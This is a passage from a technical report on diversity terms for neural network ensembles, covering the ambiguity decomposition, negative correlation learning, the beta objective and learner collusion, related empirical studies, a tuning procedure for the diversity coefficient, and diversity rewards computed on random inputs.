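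$$f_m-y=(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the members produces a cross term, $2(\bar f-y)$ times the average of $f_m-\bar f$. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes. Rearranged, the rest is

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-y)^2}_{\text{average member error}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

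Krogh and Vedelsby derived this result in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) and called the variance term the ambiguity. If the target is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The average prediction is 11, and the squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which agrees with $(11-10)^2$.

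Computing the ambiguity doesn't require the target. Since the ensemble error can't be negative, the average member error is at least as large as the ambiguity, so strong disagreement on an input proves that the members are inaccurate there on average. But members that agree can also be inaccurate: if three members make the same prediction and miss the target by 4, their ambiguity is zero and their squared error is 16. Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training examples for five small networks learning a square wave. At each step they labelled whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest ambiguity, and the ensemble generalised better than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

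The formula doesn't imply that more disagreement makes an ensemble more accurate, because the average member error may rise too. If the outer predictions in the example move from 8 and 14 to 5 and 17, the variance rises from 6 to 24 and the average member error from 7 to 25, so the ensemble error is still 1. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that designers should manage diversity as part of a trade-off instead of maximising it. They add that the formula holds only for squared loss with averaged predictions, although people often cite it to explain why all ensembles work.

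### Negative correlation learning

The best-known diversity term for regression takes its name from the covariance between members. Over repeated training runs, the expected squared error of an ensemble with a noise-free target is

$$(\text{average bias})^2+\frac1M(\text{average variance})+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)(\text{average covariance}).$$

Adding members shrinks the variance part but not the covariance part. Members whose errors tend to go in opposite directions have negative covariance, which lowers the total. In *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), Liu and Yao trained the networks together with a penalty meant to produce such errors. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give the loss for member $m$ as

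$$\ell_m=\tfrac12(f_m-y)^2+\lambda\,(f_m-\bar f)\sum_{j\ne m}(f_j-\bar f).$$

The penalty multiplies the member's deviation from the average by the total deviation of the other members. Because all the deviations sum to zero, the other members' total is $-(f_m-\bar f)$, and the penalty equals $-(f_m-\bar f)^2$. In the example, the member that predicts 8 has a deviation of −3, the other two deviations total +3, and the penalty is −9. The penalty averages −6 over the three members, which is the negative of their variance. Negative correlation learning therefore subtracts a multiple of the ambiguity from the ordinary loss.

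Brown and colleagues found that the penalty could improve accuracy considerably. When twelve small networks were trained to predict a chemical property of drug-like compounds, their test error was 0.587 with the penalty and 0.769 without it. A Gaussian process reached 0.601. The gains were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the networks grew, although even the largest networks had only 12 hidden units. On a dataset of Boston house prices, two older ensemble methods, bagging and boosting, did better than the penalty. These results all concern the accuracy of the average prediction, and the experiments didn't test whether disagreement between the networks became a better measure of uncertainty.

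### Diversity for other losses

The ambiguity is the average member error minus the ensemble error. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, use this difference to define diversity for any loss $L$:

$$\mathrm{DIV}=\frac1M\sum_m L(f_m,y)-L(\bar f,y).$$

For convex losses, diversity is never negative. In classification, its form depends on whether the ensemble averages its members' raw scores for each class or their probabilities. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

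Averaging the scores gives a prediction $\bar q$ proportional to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities:

$$\bar q(c)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\frac1M\sum_m\ln p_m(c)\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss of the ensemble is $-\ln\bar q(y)$, which equals the average member loss plus $\ln Z$. The diversity is therefore $-\ln Z$, whatever the true class. Substituting the formula for $\bar q$ into the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same value:

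$$\mathrm{DIV}_{\text{scores}}=\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\|p_m)=-\ln Z.$$

Plain ensembles usually average probabilities. The diversity is then

$$\mathrm{DIV}_{\text{probabilities}}=\frac1M\sum_m\ln\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_m(y)},$$

which depends on the true class and on nothing but the probabilities that the members give to it. The difference is visible with two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5):

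| What the ensemble averages | Ensemble prediction | Diversity if class 1 is true | Diversity if class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Probabilities | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.04 | 0.29 |

When the ensemble averages probabilities, the same disagreement produces more diversity if the true class has a low probability. Jeffares and colleagues show that, for any smooth loss, diversity is a variance weighted by the curvature of the loss. For cross-entropy with averaged probabilities and small disagreements, this is approximately the variance of the true-class probability divided by $2\bar p(y)^2$. Neither kind of diversity is identical to the mutual information score, which is 0.10 for these two members. Training with either one therefore does not directly optimise the score of a detector that uses mutual information.

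Under this definition, diversity can be negative when the loss is the error rate of a majority vote, which isn't smooth. If only one of three members is right and the other two choose the same wrong class, the members' average error rate is 2/3 and the vote's is 1, so the diversity is −1/3. Wood and colleagues conclude that the effect of disagreement on this loss depends on the labels.

### Setting up the objective with β

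Once diversity has a definition, a designer can give it an adjustable weight in the training loss. Jeffares and colleagues write the objective as

$$\mathcal L_\beta=\text{average member loss}-\beta\,\mathrm{DIV}=(1-\beta)\,(\text{average member loss})+\beta\,(\text{ensemble loss}).$$

With β = 0, each member trains independently, as in a plain ensemble. With β = 1, the average member loss cancels, and training minimises the loss of the combined prediction, as if the ensemble were one large network. This is called joint training. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two objectives.

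The gradients show what changes for an individual member. With half the squared error as the loss, and leaving out a common factor of $1/M$, the derivative with respect to $f_m$ is

$$(1-\beta)(f_m-y)+\beta(\bar f-y).$$

Suppose a member predicts 8 when the target is 10 and the average is 11. At β = 0 the derivative is −2, so gradient descent raises the prediction towards the target. At β = 0.5 the derivative is −0.5, so the prediction still rises, but more slowly. At β = 1 the derivative is +1, and gradient descent lowers the prediction, away from the target, because the average is too high. The direction changes at β = 2/3.

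The same expression links β to the strength λ of negative correlation learning, but the conversion depends on how the code computes gradients. Liu and Yao treated $\bar f$ as a constant when they differentiated the penalty, which gives β = λ. Brown and colleagues point out that this is inconsistent, since $\bar f$ changes with $f_m$. Differentiating each member's own loss correctly gives β = 2λ(1 − 1/M). Modern code often differentiates the sum of all members' losses, which gives β = 2λ. For five members, λ = 0.5 therefore corresponds to a β of 0.5, 0.8 or 1 depending on the implementation, so a published coefficient is hard to reuse without the code.

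Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training gave worse test results than independent training, even though it minimises the loss that matters at test time. They attribute this to learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions, as in the example with 5 and 17. The next section covers this problem and the reason for keeping β at or below 1.

### What other terms push apart

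Many classification methods keep the average member loss but subtract λ times some other measure of disagreement. Their effects differ because they compare different parts of the predictions. Two pairs of members illustrate this, with the first of three classes as the true one:

- **Pair A** predicts (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4). The members agree about the true class and differ about the wrong ones.
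- **Pair B** predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The members differ about the true class and divide the remaining probability in the same way.

| Term | Reward for one training example | What it compares | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\frac{1}{2(M-1)\max_m p_m(y)}\sum_m\big(p_m(y)-\bar p(y)\big)^2$ | True-class probabilities | 0 | 0.04 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$ | Whole predictions | 0.28 | 0.10 |
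| ADP determinant | $\det(U^\top U)$ | Wrong-class probabilities | 1 | 0 |

The variance and Jensen–Shannon formulas come from *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), which tested several terms from earlier work. The Jensen–Shannon term is the mutual information score computed on training inputs. It needs no label and rewards disagreement about any class. Another version compares each ensemble member with the average of the others.

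Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed ADP ("adaptive diversity promoting"), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, to protect ensembles against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. They wanted the members to agree on the right class and differ about the wrong ones, so that an alteration that fools one member is less likely to fool the rest. Each column of $U$ contains one member's wrong-class probabilities, scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that these columns span. For two members it is $1-(u_1\cdot u_2)^2$, which is 0 if their wrong-class probabilities are in the same proportions and 1 if they give probability to entirely different wrong classes.

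This determinant has no effect on the best solution if used alone. Scaling the columns removes the amount of wrong-class probability, so two members that put 0.0001 on different wrong classes earn the full reward. The cross-entropy loss can then push that amount towards zero, and Pang and colleagues prove that the optimum is the same as without the determinant. Their loss therefore also rewards the entropy of the averaged prediction:

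$$\sum_m L(p_m,y)-\lambda_1H(\bar p)-\lambda_2\ln\det(U^\top U).$$

The entropy reward keeps some probability on the wrong classes. If the wrong classes divide evenly among the members, then at the theoretical optimum each member spreads this probability over a separate share of them.

Pang and colleagues trained three small networks on CIFAR-10. Adding the diversity term raised the members' average error from 8.5% to 9.5% but slightly lowered the ensemble's error, from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under a standard iterative attack, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. The entropy reward alone raised it to 43.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the determinant.

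A diversity term can also act on internal features, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its prediction. *DIBS* (Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021) does this with a diversity-inducing information bottleneck. All members share an encoder, which turns the image into a common set of features. Each member has its own head, which draws a random feature vector from the encoder's output and makes a prediction from it. A discriminator network receives pairs of these vectors. An adversarial loss trains the heads so that vectors from different heads are easy to tell apart but vectors from the same head are not, and trains the discriminator towards the opposite goal. The bottleneck limits how much information about the image each vector keeps by holding the vectors close to a standard normal distribution.

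The last layers can map two different feature vectors to the same probabilities, so different features don't guarantee different predictions. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless report a relative improvement of more than 5% in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Besides the diversity loss, their method adds a shared encoder and a bottleneck that a plain ensemble lacks, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

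### Why the effect on unfamiliar inputs is indirect

All these terms compare the members on training inputs, where the labels already specify the correct output. With squared error, the β objective is $(1-\beta)$ times the average member loss plus β times the ensemble loss, and neither part can be negative. If β is below 1 and the networks are flexible enough to fit every training target, the minimum is zero, and training reaches it only when every member fits every target exactly. A plain ensemble's objective has the same solutions, and in all of them the members agree on the training inputs. The diversity term can influence which solution training reaches, but the objective is no lower for solutions whose members disagree on other inputs.

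In the two-weight model from the start of this report, the diversity term does not change the disagreement that remains after training. Each gradient step still changes both weights equally, so for any 0 ≤ β < 1, the two example members still output 1.4 and 0.4 at the unfamiliar input (2, 0).

In classification, a diversity term with a large enough weight λ can lower the total loss when members disagree on training examples they have already fitted. Suppose that each of $M$ members gives the true class almost all the probability, and that each then moves a small amount ε from the true class to a different wrong class. The average cross-entropy loss rises by about ε, and the Jensen–Shannon term rises by ε ln M. The move therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1/ln M, which is 0.62 for five members.

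Such disagreement can make detection harder, because it raises the uncertainty scores of familiar inputs. ADP is an extreme case. With the settings Pang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the formula for the optimum gives the true class a probability of about 0.59. Each of the three members divides the rest among three wrong classes, with no overlap between members. The mutual information score of a training image is then about 0.45, even though every member chooses the correct label. An unfamiliar image would have to score higher than this to stand out.

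Disagreement about the true class can also damage the ensemble's predictions. If two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.010. Changing these probabilities to 1 and 0.8 lowers the average to 0.9 and raises the loss to 0.105. Abe and colleagues found that a plain ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which a diversity term increased disagreement the most, so the term doesn't single out likely errors. Regression is less vulnerable because its outputs aren't limited to a range, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

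A diversity term could still help despite these arguments, since real training usually stops before reaching an exact optimum. A network also uses the same weights for every input, so pushing members apart on the training data may change their predictions elsewhere. But the measured effects are mixed. In *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022) trained five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, with three runs of each method. The two columns on the right show results for heavily corrupted test images.

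| Diversity term | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 0.023 | 54.3% | 0.170 |
| Negative correlation | 93.4% | 0.023 | 53.8% | 0.164 |
| ADP | 93.3% | 0.032 | 54.9% | 0.126 |

ADP improved calibration on the corrupted images and worsened it on the clean ones. Negative correlation could have little effect, because training became unstable unless its coefficient was 0.00001 or less. ADP improved calibration on corrupted images more in an ensemble whose members shared most of their weights, where calibration error fell from 0.285 to 0.171. Sharing weights tends to make the members' predictions less diverse.

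Mehrtens and colleagues also state that terms computed on the training data do poorly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They were proposing a competing term computed on other inputs, so their claim needs independent support. A fair test has to measure disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because a term that raises every disagreement score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged.

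## Setting the strength of the diversity term

In the objective "average member loss minus β times diversity", β sets how much the members' error can increase in exchange for more disagreement between them. For the usual losses, β has a firm upper limit of 1. Large classifiers often lose accuracy at values well below that limit, but many ensembles of small networks benefit from a positive β.

### Why β must not exceed 1

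In the earlier example with a target of 10, moving the outer two predictions from 8 and 14 to 5 and 17 left the ensemble error at 1. With β = 1.1, the loss is the average member error minus 1.1 times the variance. The move lowers this loss from 7 − 6.6 = 0.4 to 25 − 26.4 = −1.4, even though it makes the members much less accurate and does not improve the ensemble.

| Outer predictions | Average member error | Variance | Loss at β = 0.9 | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 1.1 |
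|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 7 | 6 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 and 17 | 25 | 24 | 3.4 | 1 | −1.4 |
| −19 and 41 | 601 | 600 | 61 | 1 | −59 |

When the strength of the diversity term is below 1, spreading the ensemble members apart raises the loss. At 1, spreading them doesn't change the loss, and above 1 it lowers the loss without limit, so training has no minimum to reach.

Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens with any loss that can grow without limit, including cross-entropy. In classification, a single member can cause it. Suppose that four of five members give the true class a probability of 0.99, while the fifth member's probability falls towards 0. The averaged probability never drops below 0.79, so the ensemble loss stays under 0.24, but the fifth member's loss grows without limit. With β = 1.1, the objective has fallen to about −0.67 when that member's probability is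 $10^{-20}$. The Brier score has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

An older result for regression allowed β up to $M/(M-1)$, which is 1.25 for five members. Up to that value, the loss still curves upwards when one member moves and the others stay fixed. But training moves all the members at once, and when β is above 1, two members can lower the loss by moving in opposite directions.

### Why trouble starts suddenly near 1

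The gradient given earlier for squared error, $(1-\beta)(f_m-y)+\beta(\bar f-y)$, shows what holds the members together. Subtracting its average over all members leaves

$$(1-\beta)(f_m-\bar f),$$

which is the part that pulls member $m$ towards the ensemble's average. At β = 0.5 this pull has half its original strength, at β = 0.9 a tenth, and at β = 1 it is gone. Above 1 its sign changes and it pushes the members apart.

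Jeffares and colleagues describe the same effect as a shift in the target. Suppose that each member trains towards $\tilde y=y-\alpha(\bar f-y)$ instead of $y$, so that it compensates for the ensemble's current error. Since $f_m-\tilde y=(f_m-\bar f)+(1+\alpha)(\bar f-y)$, the average squared error against the shifted target is the variance plus $(1+\alpha)^2$ times the ensemble error. Up to a constant factor, this is the β objective with

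$$\beta=1-\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

If the target is 10 and the ensemble predicts 11, β = 0.75 corresponds to α = 1 and a shifted target of 9, while β = 0.99 corresponds to α = 9 and a shifted target of 1. A small increase in β near 1 therefore trains the members toward targets far from the truth, and a grid of evenly spaced β values can miss the change.

### Learner collusion

Joint training, at β = 1, still has a well-defined loss. Jeffares and colleagues compared joint with independent training on ImageNet, using eight network designs and ensembles of three to ten members. Independent training was more accurate in every comparison. With five ResNet-18 members, independent training reached 68.10% accuracy and joint training reached 62.74%. Across the eight designs, the gap ranged from 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points.

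Their explanation for this gap is learner collusion. In its simplest form, every member learns the same function $f$ and adds its own constant $c_m$, and the constants sum to zero. The ensemble then predicts exactly $f$, however large the constants are. The variance is the average of $c_m^2$, which can be huge even though the ensemble contains no more information than a single network. An uncertainty score based on this disagreement would be equally high for every input.

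Jeffares and colleagues looked for three signs of collusion in small networks trained on four tabular regression datasets. They raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment ten times.

If members collude, their diversity should be far larger than the ensemble's error. On the test data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β but rose steeply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.

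Part of this diversity should also disappear when the constants are removed. The researchers computed each member's average deviation from the ensemble over the test set and subtracted it from all of that member's predictions. These corrections sum to zero, so the ensemble's predictions don't change. At β = 1, this typically removed about half of the diversity. The rest could be real or come from offsets that vary with the input, which this test can't detect.

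Finally, colluding members should depend on each other. For a target of 10, an ensemble whose members predict 5, 11 and 17 has a squared error of 1, and so does one whose members predict 8, 11 and 14. Dropping one member at random raises the average squared error to 7 for the first ensemble and 2.5 for the second. Jeffares and colleagues dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each model. The error rose sharply for ensembles trained near β = 1 and only slightly for the others.

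Collusion does harm when the offsets cancel less well on new data than on the training data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss than independent training did. The jointly trained ensembles became diverse early in training, and their members became more accurate only later. The exception among the four tabular datasets was one about Facebook posts, where diversity also grew sharply but the test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that nearly all the useful information in that dataset lay in a single feature, so an ensemble of independent members had no advantage for joint training to remove.

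### Weak members in joint classification

Earlier researchers attributed the failure of joint training to identical gradients. If an ensemble averages its members' raw scores, the gradient that reaches each member's scores depends only on the ensemble's prediction, so it is the same for every member. Jeffares and colleagues reply that joint training also fails when the ensemble averages probabilities, even though its members then get different gradients.

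Their formulas for averaged probabilities point to another problem. Compared with independent training, joint training multiplies the gradient of member $m$'s scores by

$$\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)},$$

its probability for the true class divided by the ensemble's. Consider two members that give the true class 0.9 and 0.1. Under independent training, the weaker member gets nine times as strong a correction as the stronger one. Under joint training, both get the same correction, and the weaker member's is only a fifth of what it was. A member that falls behind therefore learns more slowly, which may help explain why some members of jointly trained ensembles perform much worse than others. A β below 1 restores part of the missing correction.

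Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random subset of members from each training batch, so that no member could depend on another specific member. Diversity fell as intended, but the members became weaker and the ensemble was no better. Each member trained on only part of the data, which has the same drawback as giving every member a random sample.

Values of β between 0 and 1 did better. In most of the image experiments, accuracy dropped mainly as β approached 1. With small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, an intermediate β gave the lowest test loss for ensembles of both five and ten members. These results rule out β = 1, but a moderate diversity term could still be useful, at least in small networks.

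### Small networks gain and large ones lose

Abe and colleagues tested how the effect of a diversity term depends on the size of the ensemble members. They trained 574 ensembles, usually with four members, on four image datasets, encouraging diversity in some and discouraging it in others. The small networks were LeNet, a design from the 1990s, and an 8-layer ResNet. The large networks included ResNet-18 and several other modern designs. They used four diversity terms: the β objective's own term, the variance of the true-class probabilities, and two versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

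The paper calls the strength γ and is inconsistent about its sign. According to the text, negative values encourage diversity, which agrees with the formula for the β objective, where γ = −β. But the general formula for the other three terms subtracts γ times the diversity, so a negative γ would discourage diversity. Using that formula with the recommended signs therefore has the opposite of the intended effect.

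Encouraging diversity raised accuracy in 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. In 134 large-network ensembles, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in 29%. An ensemble counted as better or worse if its accuracy differed from that of plain ensembles by more than two standard errors. The results for each term in the paper's appendix also add up to 73%, but a summary table there gives 66 of 85 (78%).

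| Diversity term | Small networks: better | Small networks: worse | Large networks: better | Large networks: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β objective | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all members | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |
| Jensen–Shannon, one member against the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |

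The percentages count ensembles, each trained at one strength, so they depend on which strengths the researchers tried and don't measure how likely a carefully tuned term is to help. Still, if moderate strengths reliably helped large networks, more than about one in ten of the large-network ensembles should have improved.

On ImageNet, three-member ensembles of ResNet-18 reached 71.49% accuracy at β = 0, 71.10% at β = 0.5 and 70.16% at β = 0.9. In Jeffares and colleagues' experiment with the same design, joint training lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The two studies used different training settings and ensemble sizes, but their results are consistent with a drop in accuracy that is small at moderate β and grows quickly near 1.

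Abe and colleagues found that discouraging diversity worsened 56% of small-network ensembles, while about three quarters of large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. This result doesn't justify discouraging diversity for someone who wants to use disagreement as a warning, because doing so also reduces disagreement on ordinary inputs and perhaps on unfamiliar ones.

They also assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from independently trained networks. Among ensembles whose members performed equally well, those that mixed designs did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall had the strongest members and very little diversity. Using stronger members is therefore a serious alternative to adding a diversity term if the goal is accuracy.

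### Why confident, correct predictions suffer

When an ensemble is already confident and correct, its members can disagree very little without making its prediction worse. Suppose that four members give the true class an average probability of 0.99. No probability can exceed 1, so the members are most diverse when three give 1 and one gives 0.96. Their diversity under the β objective is then only 0.00016, and any more would lower the ensemble's probability for the true class.

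When an ensemble's prediction is uncertain, its members can disagree much more. If the average prediction is 0.5, two members can predict 0.8 and two 0.2, which gives a diversity of 0.22 without changing the ensemble's prediction. Small networks make more of these uncertain predictions, and more errors that disagreement might correct. Large networks mostly make confident predictions. Abe and colleagues found that about 55% of a ResNet-50 ensemble's predictions on ImageNet had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

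Regression has no such ceiling, so ensemble members can disagree without making the ensemble worse, but this freedom also makes collusion possible. Jeffares and colleagues found their clearest signs of collusion in regression.

Abe and colleagues checked this explanation in three ways:

- They trained large image classifiers with squared error, which puts no limits on the outputs. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. The paper calls these regression ensembles, but the task was still to classify images, so the result supports the argument about output limits more than it predicts what happens in ordinary regression.
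- They used label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the true class and so reduces its confidence. This softened the loss of accuracy, but accuracy still fell as diversity rose.
- They trained networks of four sizes on a table of forest data. The largest did worse at every strength and the smallest did better at every strength. The second-largest improved with a moderate diversity term and then fell below the plain ensemble as the term grew stronger.

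The forest result matters most for tuning. It suggests that the best strength changes gradually with network size, so a coefficient tuned on a small prototype may harm the full-sized system.

The study measured accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and calibration, as well as accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. It didn't test how well the models detect unfamiliar inputs. A diversity term that lowers accuracy could still make disagreement a better sign that an input is unfamiliar, although these terms also raised disagreement on ordinary test images.

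### A disagreement penalty against resampling

In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) compared a diversity term with a simpler way of making ensemble members differ. They used records from 2,039 people to predict how patients' diagnoses, test scores and brain measurements would change over five years. Each of the five ensemble members had an encoder, which summarised a patient's history as a list of numbers, and a generator, which produced forecasts from that summary.

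The researchers trained the ensemble in four ways and used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, to measure how much the encoders' summaries differed. Diversity rose by 0.042 over a single model when the members differed only in their seeds. Adding a penalty on similar summaries gave a gain of 0.041, so the penalty didn't measurably increase diversity. Randomly masking input features during training gave 0.035. Bootstrap resampling, in which each member trains on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, gave 0.082.

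This is weak evidence against diversity terms in general. The penalty compared internal summaries rather than predictions, and the study reports only one result for it, not results for a range of strengths. The measure is also doubtful. Encoders that start from different random weights can store the same information in different positions or with opposite signs, so their summaries can point in unrelated directions even if their forecasts agree.

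Hariharan and colleagues chose resampling for the rest of their analysis and tested the ensemble on 300 patients from another study. Its epistemic standard deviation was 1.21 to 1.47 times as large for these patients as for the original group, depending on the measurement. The 30% of records with the highest uncertainty contained about 61% of the misclassified cases. The uncertainty estimate is therefore a useful warning signal, but the researchers didn't run the other three ensembles on these patients, so it is unclear whether resampling produced this result. The paper also describes the final ensemble inconsistently, since according to its methods section all members trained on the same data.

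Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse predictions when they used resampling. This comparison leaves out that drawback, because a higher diversity figure doesn't show whether the members became less accurate. Resampling still belongs among the baselines for a diversity term, because it needs no coefficient and little extra code.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure applies to diversity terms computed on the training data. The default is β = 0, because the evidence for large classifiers mostly favours a plain ensemble.

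1. **Measure the random variation.** Train at least three plain ensembles with different seeds and record how much their results vary. Without this, it is easy to mistake a lucky seed for the effect of the diversity term.

2. **Check the code on fixed numbers.** For predictions of 8, 11 and 14, a target of 10 and β = 0.5, the squared-error objective should be 7 − 3 = 4. A result of 10 means that the sign is wrong. The gradients for the three predictions should be in the ratio −0.5 : 1 : 2.5. A different ratio means that the coefficient in the code isn't β and needs converting.

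3. **Try a few values on the full-sized network.** For the β objective, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are a reasonable start. Values above 0.9 are worth trying only if 0.9 gives the best results. Keep the members' size, the number of members and the length of training the same throughout.

4. **Search separately for each other term.** A λ of 0.5 means different things for different terms. For the Jensen–Shannon term that compares all members, a search can start at a tenth of the threshold derived earlier, 1/ln M, and double the value each time. For the version that compares one member with the rest, Abe and colleagues cite a proof that, with squared error, a minimum is guaranteed only below a strength of 4. They know of no published limit for the variance term.

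5. **Choose in two stages.** Discard every setting whose NLL on familiar validation data is worse than the plain ensemble's by more than the random variation. Among the rest, choose the one that best separates familiar inputs from a validation set of unfamiliar ones. If none beats the plain ensemble, use β = 0.

6. **Confirm the choice.** Retrain the chosen setting and the plain ensemble with new seeds and compare them on data that played no part in the search. The best of many settings usually looks better in the search than it really is.

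If the diversity term improves results, the ensemble trained with it should also be compared with a plain ensemble that uses the same total computation, such as one with an extra member or slightly larger members.

Collusion may not show up in a single validation score, so it helps to log the following quantities for every setting, alongside the plain ensemble's values.

| Quantity | Warning sign |
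|---|---|
| Total training loss in the β objective | It falls below zero with squared error or cross-entropy, which is impossible for β between 0 and 1 unless the code has a mistake |
| Average member loss and ensemble loss, separately | The members get worse while the ensemble's validation loss stays the same or rises |
| Ratio of diversity to ensemble error | It jumps between two neighbouring values of β |
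| Share of diversity due to constant offsets | It is much larger than in the plain ensemble |
| Error after dropping a fifth of the members at random | It rises much more than in the plain ensemble |
| Accuracy of the best and worst members | The gap widens, so a few members do most of the work |
| Gap between training and validation loss | It grows faster than in the plain ensemble |
| Disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, separately | Both rise, but the overlap between them doesn't shrink |

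Subtracting constant offsets works for regression and for classifiers that average raw scores. If a classifier averages probabilities, changing the members' scores also changes the ensemble's prediction, so dropping members is the better test. Dropping each member in turn, instead of choosing at random, is practical for a small ensemble and also shows whether the ensemble depends on one particular member.

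## Encouraging disagreement without examples of unfamiliar inputs

A diversity term computed on the training inputs conflicts with the labels, because it encourages disagreement where the right answer is known. A designer who has only labelled training data can try to create disagreement on other inputs by comparing the ensemble members on artificial inputs, pushing their weights apart, giving them different built-in random functions, or training them on different selections of the data. These methods all depend on a guess about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

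### Rewarding variance on random inputs

The members of a small ensemble can agree far from the training data purely by chance. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, call this uncertainty collapse. In their one-dimensional example, a plain ensemble of four networks was overconfident in a region without data, and so was one of 120 networks. Their remedy, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), rewards variance between the members across the whole input space. The loss is

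$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[L_m(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Big[\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $L_m$ is the NLL of member $m$, $\mu_m$ is its predicted mean and $Q$ is the uniform distribution over all inputs within fixed bounds. Each training step uses a batch of labelled examples for the first term and an equally large batch of random inputs for the second. The random inputs need no labels.

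In the two-weight model from the start of this report, a member that fits the training data outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2+d\,(x_1-x_2)/2$, so two such members differ only in $d$, which the data leave undetermined. MOD rewards variance on random inputs, which usually have $x_1\ne x_2$, so it drives the two values of $d$ apart without raising the training error. If outputs are unbounded, any positive λ therefore makes the variance grow for as long as training continues. For this reason, Jain and colleagues assume bounded targets, and the small networks in their experiments end in a sigmoid, which keeps each output between 0 and 1 and the variance between members at or below 0.25.

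### The argument for uniform sampling

The designer doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Let $P$ be the distribution of those inputs and $Q$ the sampling distribution. Jain and colleagues measure the mismatch between the two by $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ and look for the $Q$ with the smallest worst-case mismatch.

If there are $N$ possible inputs, the worst $P$ puts all its probability on the input that is least likely under $Q$. The mismatch is then minus the logarithm of that smallest probability. A uniform $Q$ gives every input a probability of $1/N$, so its worst case is $\ln N$. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, so its worst case is larger. With four inputs, for example, the worst case is 1.39 for uniform sampling and 2.30 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A similar proof covers continuous inputs if the densities have fixed bounds.

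This justifies uniform sampling only for someone who knows nothing about future inputs, and even the best achievable worst case can be very bad. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so $\ln N$ is about 17,000. The theorem also doesn't show that disagreement on samples from $Q$ leads to disagreement on samples from $P$. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on how the data are coded. For example, squares with evenly spread side lengths don't have evenly spread areas.

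### The variants and the choice of λ

A distance-weighted variant, MOD-R, concentrates the reward on random inputs far from the data. It weights each random input by the sum of its squared distances to the five nearest training examples in the current batch, divided by the largest such sum among the random inputs. For example, sums of 2, 5 and 10 become weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

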